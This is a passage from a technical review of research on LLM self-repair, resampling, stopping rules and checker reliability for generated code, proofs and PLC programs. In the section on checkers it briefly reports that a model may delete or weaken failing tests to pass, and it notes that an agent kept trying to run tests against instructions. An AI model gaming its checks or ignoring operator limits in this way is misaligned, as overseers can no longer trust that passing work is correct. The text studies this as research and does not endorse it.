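| Its failed proof and the compiler's error | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and an error from another problem | 26–27 | 12–16 |
| The compiler's error alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Qwen did much worse when its prompt included its own failed proof, and adding the correct error message undid most of the harm. A wrong message helped much less, so Qwen was using the message's content. Still, no kind of feedback beat a fresh attempt. Including a failed proof of a different theorem did little harm, which is better evidence than Verma's that the damage comes from the model's own attempt rather than from a longer prompt.

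Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems in which the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. On those, the error message identified a specific, easily corrected fault, and Qwen solved 25 instead of 8. On the other 117, the message made little difference. DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from the messages. It had learned an older version of Lean's library, and the error for a name that no longer exists does not include the new name. Many of the failed scripts in the scheduling study by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also misused a programming interface, so error messages may not supply the information needed to fix them either.

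Li and Li also ran up to 64 attempts in sequence, on 11 problems for each model. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when repairing its proofs with the earlier failures and their errors in context, and in 62.8% with fresh attempts, though this difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. The history made the average repair prompt more than 9,000 tokens long, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh prompt, so repair did even worse relative to fresh attempts when total tokens were equal.

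### A study in which repair did better

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about self-repair. It compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195k | 219k |
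| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112k | 231k |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155k | 255k |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102k | 223k |

Repair matched or beat resampling on three of the four models and used fewer tokens on all four. But repair stopped at the first program that passed, so it needed only 225 to 341 model calls for the whole set. Resampling appears to have drawn all five samples for every problem, or 820 calls, even though the models solved most problems at the first attempt.

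A working system would stop resampling as soon as a program passed. Each resampling call used about 270 to 310 tokens, and each repair call used 450 to 580, mainly because resampling prompts didn't include a failed program. If resampling had stopped at the first success and needed about as many calls as repair, it would have used 61,000 to 91,000 tokens, fewer than repair used with every model. The stopping rule is therefore enough to explain repair's token savings, and a fair rule would probably reverse them.

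Temperature is harder to rule out as an explanation for the pass rates. Repair ran at temperature zero and resampling at 0.8. Blind resampling needs some randomness because the same prompt would otherwise produce much the same program every time, but it could still have started with one attempt at temperature zero, as Verma's version did. Arimbur did not test repair at 0.8, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of temperature.

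The differences in pass rates are also small. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems with repair than with resampling, but its first-attempt score on an unchanged prompt varied by five problems between sessions.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Resampling beat repair with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of Arimbur's four models. The other three solved between 76% and 88% of the problems at the first attempt, more than any of Verma's models did on MBPP+. For models that strong, Verma's results would suggest roughly a tie or a small lead for repair.

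### Richer feedback than an error message

Some errors give much more information than others about what to fix. A wrong answer, for example, shows that a program has a fault but not where it is. Arimbur's models repaired only about 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer, compared with about 77% of those that failed because of an undefined name.

Adnan and Kuhn describe this in bits of information. If the fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass-or-fail verdict, y the program's output and τ its trace, a record of the values of its variables at each step. The trace determines the output, and the output determines the verdict, so

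I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I is the amount by which each kind of feedback reduces the uncertainty about L. A verdict carries at most one bit, while a trace can carry many. But the inequality only describes what the feedback contains. The model may be unable to use it, and a long trace may distract it.

Adnan and Kuhn tested this on tasks that four Qwen2.5 models, from 7B to 72B, still got wrong after a first attempt and five repairs. They compared six fresh attempts with a new repair loop, also limited to six calls, that showed the model its program annotated with values from a failing run.

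On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use a wide range of software libraries, the loop with traces solved 299 of 1,014 cases (29.5%, although the abstract says 26.7%), and fresh attempts solved 227 (22.4%). On HumanEval, the loop solved 21 of 40 and fresh attempts solved 20. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the loop solved 22 of 449 and fresh attempts solved 29, but the difference is not significant. The authors suspect that models fail these problems because they choose the wrong algorithm, in which case a trace just records the steps of that wrong algorithm.

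On BigCodeBench, the advantage of the loop with traces over fresh attempts grew with model size. Fresh attempts solved 26% of the tasks the 7B model had left unsolved but 16% of those the 72B model had left unsolved, while the loop with traces solved between 27% and 33% at every size. Larger models leave harder tasks unsolved, and Adnan and Kuhn suggest that they also tend to write the same wrong program when they start again. With traces, the models resubmitted an unchanged program in 8% of retries, compared with 28% in the ordinary loop.

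These results show that a feedback loop can beat fresh attempts, but they don't show that the traces caused the improvement, because Adnan and Kuhn did not run the ordinary loop a second time on the same tasks. A second run would have started with a new first attempt and would probably have solved some of them too.

### How far do the small-model results carry?

Verma, İşcan, and Li and Li tested models of 0.5B to 27B parameters on short programs and proofs, and Li and Li switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Their results are a good reason to include blind resampling in any test of a feedback loop, but they are weak evidence of how the best current models respond to feedback. They do not show that a frontier model would do better without seeing its failed attempts.

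Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, gained clearly from feedback. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had it write rules for steering a simulated robot across a grid. The robot must visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. A checker calculates the worst-case probability that the rules meet each requirement.

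In one case, the rules gave a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle, below the required 0.7. The feedback included a position where many runs went wrong, the rule that applied there, and the collision risk of each possible move. The model then added a condition to that rule to exclude risky moves.

On new random grids, rules written with such feedback met every requirement in 91.3% of cases. Rules from independent restarts, which used the same average of about 56 model calls, did so in 77.0%, and rules from a single call in 76.2%. Restarts were therefore barely better than a single call here, and the advantage of feedback over restarts was significant. On maps with a regular layout, feedback reached 89.4% and restarts 75.0%, but results varied widely between runs. On a task based on a Mars rover, both methods succeeded every time.

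The system with feedback also made fresh starts. On the random grids, it ran eight separate chains of up to seven rounds each, then used code to pick the best rules and improve them with small edits. The result therefore favours combining feedback with fresh starts over repeatedly revising one attempt.

Arya and colleagues point out that their checker returns numbers, unlike the checkers in earlier studies where resampling did as well as feedback. The model can tell from a probability how close it is to the target. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) also reports an advantage for numerical feedback, in a search for formulas used in simulations. The checker accepted 55.0% of the programs that a model wrote with full measurements of its earlier attempts, and 16.7% of those it wrote with no record of them. This measure counts accepted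 programs rather than solved tasks, so near copies of one good program can raise it.

Li and Li also cite a theorem-proving agent by Requena and colleagues (2026) that combines frontier models with library search and control over what stays in the context. For that agent, repeated refinement cost less and needed fewer samples than repeated single attempts. This is compatible with Li and Li's own result because they gave their models raw failed proofs.

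### What happens when agents may not run code?

Another way to measure the value of feedback is to remove it. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 200 SWE-bench bugs from real Python projects. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the researchers told them in the prompt not to run tests or project scripts, and did not install the software the projects depend on.

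Preventing the agents from running code made little difference to how many bugs they fixed. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 127 bugs without running code and 131 with it. Codex with GPT-5.2 fixed 147 without and 148 with, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fixed 20 in both conditions. None of the differences was significant. However, the researchers could show that the two conditions were equivalent to within five percentage points in only one of six comparisons, so running code may still bring a small benefit.

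Claude Code did not fully obey the instruction and tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug. When the researchers blocked the test commands on 100 of the bugs, it fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything. The restriction cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and Codex's by 1% to 13%.

Lin and colleagues found two reasons why running code helped so little. Claude Code and Codex finished work on more than half of the bugs with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. When they ran tests but still failed to fix a bug, their own tests had usually passed at least once, so they had little reason to keep revising. Feedback could even hurt the weaker Qwen model. It fixed the most bugs, 31, when limited to one test run, because with unlimited runs the test output crowded its context and it more often produced no patch.

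This experiment does not compare feedback with blind resampling, because each agent made one attempt at each bug in each condition. It also uses models from 2025.

The small effect contrasts with *SimuVerity*, where Claude Opus 4.8 lost almost all of its score when it could not run simulations. The choice of tasks exaggerated that loss, but the kind of work probably matters too. An agent can often find and fix a Python bug by reading the code, but it is hard to work out the numerical results that determine how a simulated engineering system behaves without running the simulation.

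## How many rounds of revision are worth running?

Two or three rounds of revision usually produce most of the improvement, and few systems improve much after the fifth. This holds only when code sends failed outputs back to the model and leaves the others alone. If the model also rewrites outputs that are already correct, even one round can do more harm than good.

### Fixing and breaking

A round of revision can turn wrong outputs into correct ones, but it can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. Let s be the share of outputs that are correct before the round, f the fix rate (the share of wrong outputs that the round corrects) and b the break rate (the share of correct outputs that it spoils). The round changes the share of correct outputs by

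(1 − s)f − sb

The better the first attempts are, the less there is to fix and the more there is to break. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, report an extreme case with Qwen2.5 7B on the 164 HumanEval problems. The model's first call solved 156 of them. A second call then asked the model to check each program for errors, without running it. This call fixed 4 of the 8 wrong programs and broke 51 of the 156 correct ones, so f was 0.5, b was 0.327, and the change was

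(8/164 × 4/8) − (156/164 × 51/156) = −0.287

The score fell from 95.1% to 66.5%. Even if the second call had fixed all eight wrong programs, breaking 6% of the correct ones would have cancelled the gain.

Most of the damage came from the wording of the prompt, which required the model always to present the final function in a code block. The model tended to rewrite working programs instead of repeating them. With a prompt that did not force a rewrite, the second call fixed two programs and broke none. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the second call with its original prompt fixed five answers out of 500 and broke one. There the model mostly confirmed its answer, using 39 tokens on average compared with 807 on HumanEval.

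Prajapati and Mohite recommend this kind of self-review when the model gets less than 85% right on the first attempt, and advise against it above 90%. Their results suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as first-attempt accuracy, since the better prompt did no harm at 95.1%.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out what happens over many rounds. It considers one question and assumes that f and b stay the same. If s_t is the probability that the answer is correct after round t, then

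s_{t+1} = s_t(1 − b) + (1 − s_t)f

and, as the rounds continue, this probability approaches f / (f + b). Revision helps an answer whose chance of being correct is below that level and harms one whose chance is above it. As a rough illustration, the HumanEval rates above give a level of 60%. Another round with the same prompt would therefore have lowered the score again, to about 61%.

### Revising only what failed

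The simplest way to protect correct outputs is to send only failed ones back to the model. If the checker never rejects a correct output, the model cannot break one, and the balance is (1 − s)f, which cannot be negative. In the HumanEval example, revising only the eight failed programs at the same fix rate would have raised the score from 95.1% to 97.6%.

Prajapati and Mohite added a gate that skipped the second call whenever the first reply contained a complete code block, which is no evidence that the program works. The gate skipped the call on 163 of the 164 problems and left the score unchanged.

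A loop with a proper gate stops as soon as an output passes, which is called early stopping. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, measured its effect on HumanEval with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. One model wrote a program, code ran the tests, and the same model or another one revised the program using the error report. The table compares loops that ran three rounds on every program with loops that stopped once a program passed.

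| Models | Solved at first | Net change in forced rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Solved with early stopping after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B revises | 69 | −6, −7, −22 | 91, 98, 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B does both | 76 | −7, −9, −13 | 90, 92, 93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B does both | 132 | −7, −10, 0 | 136, 136, 136 |

Eight of these nine forced rounds broke more programs than they fixed, and the ninth fixed as many as it broke. But the same models made useful repairs when the loop gave them only failing programs. In the top row, early stopping gained 22 correct programs in round one, while the forced round lost six overall. If the forced round fixed the same 22, it must have broken 28 of the 69 programs that were already correct.

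These results come from single runs. Over five runs, the loop with early stopping raised Llama's average score from 46.7% to 57.3% and the coding model's from 81.5% to 85.1%. McAndrews did not compare the loop with blind resampling, and the tests that stopped the loop also determined the score, so some of this gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

A revision loop can protect good outputs without a trusted test if it has some score for comparing versions. In *ChipMATE*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to write circuits in Verilog, a hardware description language, and another to write Python programs that predict how the circuits behave. Code ran both programs on 1,000 random inputs and reported any mismatch to both models. A mismatch does not show which program is wrong, so either model may try to fix a program that was already correct.

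Yu and colleagues therefore kept a revision only if it made the two programs agree more often. With this rule, the loop scored 4.3 to 4.4 points higher than the Verilog model working alone, compared with 11.6 to 14.3 points lower without it.

### Gains by round

The most detailed figures come from *ATLAS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that translates machine code back into the intermediate form used by LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Compilers usually translate source code into an intermediate form before they produce machine code. Gemini 3 wrote a draft, and further model calls repaired it using LLVM's error messages and test results.

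The table shows the results on HumanEval functions. The last column is calculated from the pass rates, assuming that no round broke a working function.

| Round | Compiles | Passes the tests | Share of remaining failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 87.8% | 56.9% | |
| 1 | 94.8% | 78.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 88.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 91.9% | 32% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 93.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 94.5% | 18% |
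| 6 | 98.8% | 94.8% | 5% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 95.0% | 4% |

The share of remaining failures that each round fixed fell from 50% to 4%. Gains would have shrunk even at a constant fix rate, because each round leaves fewer failures for the next. But if every round had fixed half of the remaining failures, 99.7% of the functions would have passed after round seven.

The fix rate also shows how much work each success takes. In round one, the loop revised about two functions for every one it fixed, compared with about 26 in round seven. A late round can still take little work in total, because early stopping leaves few functions to revise. Zhu and colleagues set their limit at five rounds.

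Scores on database queries follow a similar curve. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that traces an error to one stage of writing a query, such as choosing the tables, and revises the instructions for that stage. On the Spider benchmark, three rounds raised GPT-5's score from about 85% to 95% and DeepSeek-R1 32B's from 72.4% to 89.5%. On BIRD, which has more complex databases, GPT-5's score rose from 56.2% to 67.8% in three rounds and then stayed level.

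Small models became more accurate at first, then less accurate. Qwen3 8B rose from 59.5% to 78.4% on Spider in three rounds, but it and Llama 3.1 8B each lost five to eight points between rounds three and six. The loop must therefore have changed some queries that were already right. It was supposed to stop once a query passed its checks, but one of those checks was another model's judgement, which can be wrong.

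Revision helps most where the first attempt leaves the most room for improvement. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 write programs that predict the stress in a material from its deformation. The models then had two rounds to improve the fit to measured data. On pig skin, the hardest material to model, average accuracy rose in both rounds. On brain tissue, it rose slightly in the first round and not in the second. On rubber, where most runs produced a very accurate program early, there was no clear trend.

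A separate model call checked each version for violations of nine physical constraints before it could be accepted. When a program failed this check, the next version passed 90% of the time with Opus and 72% of the time with Kimi. These rates are based on the checking model's own verdicts. In a sample of programs that Opus rejected when it had no numerical tools, a numerical check found that 97% met every constraint, so many of these revisions had nothing to fix.

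A few more rounds can help on larger codebases. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote tests for a missing function, wrote the function, and then revised both for up to ten rounds. The 455 functions came from eight real Python projects and were scored with the projects' own tests, which the agent could not see. Scores had nearly stopped rising by round six or seven. Raising the limit from five rounds to ten added 0.9 points with GPT-5 mini, 2.6 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.9 with Qwen3-Coder 30B, and increased input tokens by 11% to 29%.

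A small drop in score after a late round of revision does not always mean the revision did harm. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) reports average scores of 67.3%, 70.7%, 76.6% and 75.3% after zero, one, two and three revisions of a set of written instructions for using tools. Judging by the percentages, the final drop is about two tasks out of 150, which could easily be chance.

### Why the curves flatten

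Revision loops fix the easy errors first. In McAndrews's experiments on HumanEval, the loops fixed 50% to 67% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only 4% to 24% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. Arimbur's larger models showed the same pattern. After a few rounds, most of the programs still in the loop have faults that the error messages do not explain.

The errors in *ATLAS* changed in the same way. The number of faulty function names fell from 110 in the drafts to 22 by round three, and by round five most of the remaining failures were functions that ran but gave wrong results.

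Many late failures come from misunderstanding the task, and some never produce an error message. Most of TDD-Agent's remaining failures passed the tests the agent had written. If the model misreads what a function should do, it can write the same mistake into both the function and its tests, and running those tests again will not reveal the mistake.

Later rounds can also build on an early misunderstanding. Mohr and colleagues describe cases in which an early round added a table or condition that did not belong in the query, and later rounds refined the query around it instead of removing it.

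Sometimes a model cannot fix an error even when the error message is clear. McAndrews's systems all failed on the same seven of the 164 HumanEval problems. On two of these, every model kept using the same non-existent name, even though the error report identified it each time.

More informative feedback can raise the level at which a curve flattens. When Mohr and colleagues told GPT-4o which part of a query was wrong, rather than only that it was wrong, its accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.2% on BIRD and from 90.7% to 93.8% on Spider. It also used more rounds on Spider, averaging 3.1 instead of 2.3. In *ATLAS*, the loop reached 88.0% with compiler and structural checks alone and 94.5% when human-written tests were added. When a curve flattens, it is therefore often better to change the feedback than to add rounds.

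### More rounds or more candidates?

A pipeline can generate several candidates in parallel and use the checker to choose among them, instead of revising one output several times. This saves time, and a mistake in one candidate does not carry over into the others. But the main reason to revise is to use information from earlier failures, and parallel candidates are generated without it.

In *ChipMATE*, Yu and colleagues tested combinations of one to five candidates per model in each round and one to five rounds. Their 4B system did best with three candidates and three rounds, solving 75.6% of the VerilogEval problems. Adding more candidates or rounds did not steadily improve the result. The exact peak is uncertain because the same setting scored 75.0% in the study's main results.

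When a reliable test picks the winner, extra candidates should not lower the score. ChipMATE has no such test and relies on agreement between two programs, which may both be wrong. Each extra candidate adds another chance that two wrong programs will match, which may be why more candidates did not always help. The numbers that worked best for ChipMATE may therefore be a poor guide for a loop that has a good test suite.

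When the checker is reliable, whether to revise or start again depends on which is more likely to solve a task that is still failing. In the last two rounds of *ATLAS*, a revision worked only about 5% of the time, so a fresh attempt with even a modest chance of success would have done better. But fresh attempts also become less effective as the easy tasks are solved, and Zhu and colleagues did not test them at that point.

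*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that debugging becomes exponentially less effective over successive attempts. It uses each model's rate of decline to decide when to clear the conversation and return to the original problem. The fresh start counts toward the same limit of six attempts, so it replaces further revisions. Arya and colleagues' system combines revision and fresh starts differently, by using separate chains of revisions.

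### Stopping rules

A fixed limit on rounds is the easiest rule to program, but it sets the same limit for easy and hard tasks. Other rules can save rounds or protect good outputs if the system has the information those rules require.

| Rule | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed number of rounds | Gains by round on similar tasks | Rewriting correct outputs |
| Stop at the first pass | A checker that seldom rejects correct outputs or accepts wrong ones | Stopping at an output that passes but is wrong |
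| Keep a revision only if it scores higher | A numerical score for each version | Favouring outputs that exploit faults in the score |
| Stop when the expected gain is worth less than the next round costs | A quality score, records of earlier runs, and a value for each point of quality | Relying on records from tasks that differ from the current one |
| Start again after a set number of failures | Success rates for revisions and fresh attempts | Discarding an output that was nearly right |
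| Let the model decide | A model that can judge its own work | Stopping too early or revising for too long |

Engineers can combine these rules, and most loops that stop at the first pass also need a fixed limit for tasks that never pass.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that, for all three models it tested, quality improved less with each round, while token use and cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Under these conditions, the paper proves that the best policy for balancing expected gain against cost uses a single threshold that stays the same in every round. This is practical because an engineer has to choose only one number. In the paper's experiments, the best threshold consistently beat a fixed number of rounds.

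The models that control agents differ widely in how well they judge when to stop. In the first round of *TDD-Agent*, DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely stopped, even when its program had passed its own tests, and it gained the most from further rounds. It also wrote better tests than the other two models, which may explain part of the gain. From the middle rounds onward, Qwen3-Coder ended more tasks than had passed its own tests, so it sometimes submitted a function that had just failed them. A line of code that keeps the run going while those tests are failing would prevent this, but it would also block correct functions, which sometimes fail because a test is wrong.

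## How good must the checker be?

A checker has to catch the mistakes the model makes, because a loop stops as soon as an output passes, even if it is wrong. Wrong outputs that can pass therefore limit how much further attempts can improve the results. Rejecting correct outputs usually does less harm, as long as the loop can make more attempts.

A loop moves outputs towards whatever its checker rewards. If the model can edit the tests, the quickest way to pass may be to delete the failing one. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, describes a "self-repair trap" in which repeatedly repairing a test favours assertions that are easier to pass. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) used a separate model call to look for repaired tests that passed only because the repair had weakened them. It is safer to keep the checker where the model cannot change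 it.

### What each kind of checker can detect

| Checker | What it tests | A fault that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format validator | Whether the output has the required structure | Swapped "yes" and "no" labels in a process diagram |
| Compiler | Syntax, types and names | Two assignments in the wrong order |
| Test suite | Results for chosen inputs | A wrong result for an input that no test uses |
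| Simulator | Behaviour over time or under load, in chosen scenarios | A brief error between two measurements |
| Formal verifier | Whether stated properties hold in every case it covers | Harmful behaviour that no property rules out |

Checkers lower in the table usually detect more errors but take more work to set up. The ranking is only rough, because even a formal verifier can prove only the properties that someone has written down. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) tested a verifier for Ansible, a language for configuring servers. It accepted 82.9% of 334 correct programs and rejected 92.4% of 926 incorrect ones. When the task was to reboot a server if necessary, the verifier accepted some programs that always rebooted it, because the stated properties did not forbid the extra reboot.

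A verifier may also fail to reach a verdict. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a verifier on 1,293 generated programs for industrial controllers. The verifier reached a verdict on 76% to 87% of the properties of programs without timers, but on none of the 174 properties of the 32 programs with timers.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A missed fault is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that it rejects. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for their combined effect on repeated attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, m the share of wrong outputs that pass, and r the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability c = p(1 − r), and wrong and accepted with probability w = (1 − p)m. The chance of ending with a correct output after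 up to k independent attempts is

c / (c + w) × [1 − (1 − c − w)^k]

The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It does not depend on k, so the product cannot exceed it however many attempts are made. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as attempts are added. The table applies the formula to a model that is right 30% of the time.

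| Checker | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 30% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Accepts 30% of wrong outputs | 30% | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Rejects 30% of correct outputs | 21% | 69% | 91% | 100% |
| Does both | 21% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

More attempts can make up for correct outputs that the checker rejects, provided it accepts no wrong ones, but they cannot make up for wrong outputs that it accepts. Those wrong outputs limit how reliable an accepted output can be, and the limit is lowest on hard tasks, which also need the most attempts. With a checker that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects no correct ones, an accepted output is right 96% of the time if the model solves the task in 70% of attempts, but only 34% of the time if it solves it in 5%.

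False alarms are most harmful when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that fixed software bugs, a model-based checker with a strict threshold lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. In a loop that revises its outputs, a false alarm sends a correct output back to a model that may break it.

#### One well-chosen test

A small improvement to a test suite can greatly reduce missed faults. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to programs after an update to the software that runs them. In one case, Python's sum function became slightly more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those in a stored ledger. The program ran without an error, and a test with ordinary numbers might not reveal the change.

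For each task, the researchers listed every repair possible from a fixed set of code fragments, so they could count exactly how many wrong repairs a check would accept. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note that described the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the tests rejected only 1.0% of correct repairs. However, the rate depends on which wrong repairs are included. When the researchers added repairs designed to match the old results on typical inputs, 16.8% of the added repairs passed even with the extra input.

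#### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

The same tests miss a larger share of faults when the model is stronger. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using a larger test suite to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, with a steady rise in between. These are old models, but Chen, Zhu and colleagues saw a similar difference between newer ones that wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, the tests with the extra input accepted 11% of those from gpt-oss-20b and 48% of those from GPT-5.6-luna. The second figure is based on few programs, because GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes. A stronger model's accepted outputs can still be more reliable, since fewer of its outputs are wrong before testing.

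Asking several models to vote on an answer may not solve this problem. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judging models accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems, and a vote among nine calls did no better than a single call. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, voting among nine calls added one to five points.

### A program can compile and still behave wrongly

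In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a compiler misses in programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that run factory machinery. A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. It carries stored values over from one scan to the next. A mistake may therefore show in the outputs for only a few scans.

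The benchmark has 301 tasks in Structured Text, a standard PLC language. Each task has a written specification for the model, a hidden reference program and hidden input scenarios. The scenarios cover 61,424 scans in total. The evaluator runs the generated program and the reference on the same inputs, compares every output after every scan, and fails the generated program if any output differs.

One task is a shift register, which stores four bits and moves each one along when a new bit arrives. GPT-4o's program copied the new bit into the first position before moving the old ones, so the new bit filled all four positions. When a 0 arrived after 1111, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. The program compiled and ran to completion. A reset two scans after the error cleared its outputs and those of the correct program, so its outputs were right from then until the end.

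Eight models attempted every task, both by direct generation and with adapted versions of three published systems (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC) that repair code using compiler messages. Of the 9,632 results, 84.0% compiled but 72.1% behaved correctly, a gap of 11.9 percentage points. With direct generation, the gap was under four points for the shortest programs and 24 points for the longest.

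With the compiler as its only checker, the adapted LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.9% to 90.5%, but the share that behaved correctly barely changed (74.6% with direct generation and 74.4% with the adapted LLM4PLC). The original LLM4PLC also includes formal verification, which the adapted version left out.

A checker also misses more faulty programs when it compares fewer scans. Among 157 directly generated programs that behaved wrongly, comparing every second scan missed 7%, comparing every fifth missed 22%, and comparing only the last missed 62%.

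#### What candidates, repair and self-written tests add

Chen, Hu and colleagues also propose a fixed pipeline called CycleGen. The model first writes a set of tests from the specification. It then writes five programs in a separate context, without seeing the tests. Each program that the compiler's first stage rejects gets one repair attempt. Code then runs the tests on the remaining programs and picks the one that does best. The table gives averages over the eight models.

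| Arrangement | Compiles | Behaves correctly | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 84.9% | 74.6% | 1,900 |
| Five programs, first acceptable one chosen | 92.2% | 79.9% | 9,700 |
| Five programs, chosen by self-written tests | 92.2% | 81.0% | 16,000 |
| Five programs with repair, first acceptable one chosen | 94.9% | 81.7% | 11,900 |
| Full CycleGen | 94.9% | 83.3% | 18,200 |

More than half of the 8.7-point gain came from writing five programs and taking the first that passed the compiler's first stage. Adding repair gained another 1.8 points and took about 2,200 more tokens. Choosing among programs with tests the model wrote itself then gained 1.6 points and took about 6,300 more, so each point from the tests took about three times as many tokens as a point from repair.

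The gap between compiling and behaving correctly did not shrink (10.3 points for single programs, 11.6 for CycleGen), so most of the gain came from getting more programs to compile. Better selection could not have added much, because in 327 of CycleGen's 402 failures, none of the five programs was recorded as correct. Raising the number of programs from five to eight used 39% more tokens and produced four fewer correct results.

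### When the model writes its own tests

CycleGen's separate contexts prevent the model from fitting the tests to the code, but both still come from the same reading of the specification. As with TDD-Agent, a misreading can therefore end up in both the program and its tests.

Chen, Hu and colleagues checked CycleGen's tests for 24 tasks by running them on the reference programs. The tests' expected outputs were right for 84% of scans, but the correct program passed every test in only 54% of the suites. The researchers then planted small faults in the reference programs, such as a changed comparison. The suites that the original program had passed caught 73% of these faults.

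In a check-and-retry loop that required programs to pass every test, the other 46% of suites would have rejected a correct program every time. The loop would have continued until the program matched the mistake in the tests or the attempts ran out. CycleGen avoids this by using the tests only to rank programs, so a wrong test that affects every candidate equally doesn't change the ranking.

Current models also tend to write checkers that are too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checker for each of 222 tasks, then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67% of the valid solutions and rejecting 95% of the invalid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, about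 90% or more of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task.

In one task, a customer wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations, but the list left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they included that query. The model had tried the checker on its own solution, which also lacked the query. That trial failed for a different reason, and the model submitted the checker without ever seeing it accept a correct solution.

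Tests written after the code can also miss its bugs. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests while looking at a faulty program, only about 3% of the tests failed on that program and passed on the corrected one. Many of the others treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

Letting a model choose the test inputs is safer when the expected results come from another source. In *Accepted but Wrong*, they came from running the old program on the old software. A separate model that saw only the release note and the public requirements wrote up to three inputs per task. These inputs reduced the share of wrong repairs released from 41.0% to 7.0%, almost as good a result as with the researchers' own input. Inputs written by the model that made the repair also helped, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

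### Messages that show where the fault is

Verma's small models gained little more from test results than from a placebo, but feedback that locates the fault has helped larger models. *FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small separate model to predict which line of a program was most likely to be faulty. Giving GPT-4o-mini that line along with the test results raised its score from 50.3% to 54.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 53.8% to 58.5% on BigCodeBench. Nothing else in the loop changed, so the gain comes from the predicted location.

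*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports a larger difference on 40 faulty optimisation models, which describe planning problems in equations. With the same limit on attempts, repairs guided by evidence about the fault fixed 11 models, while general repairs without that evidence fixed three.

#### Richer simulator feedback in hardware design

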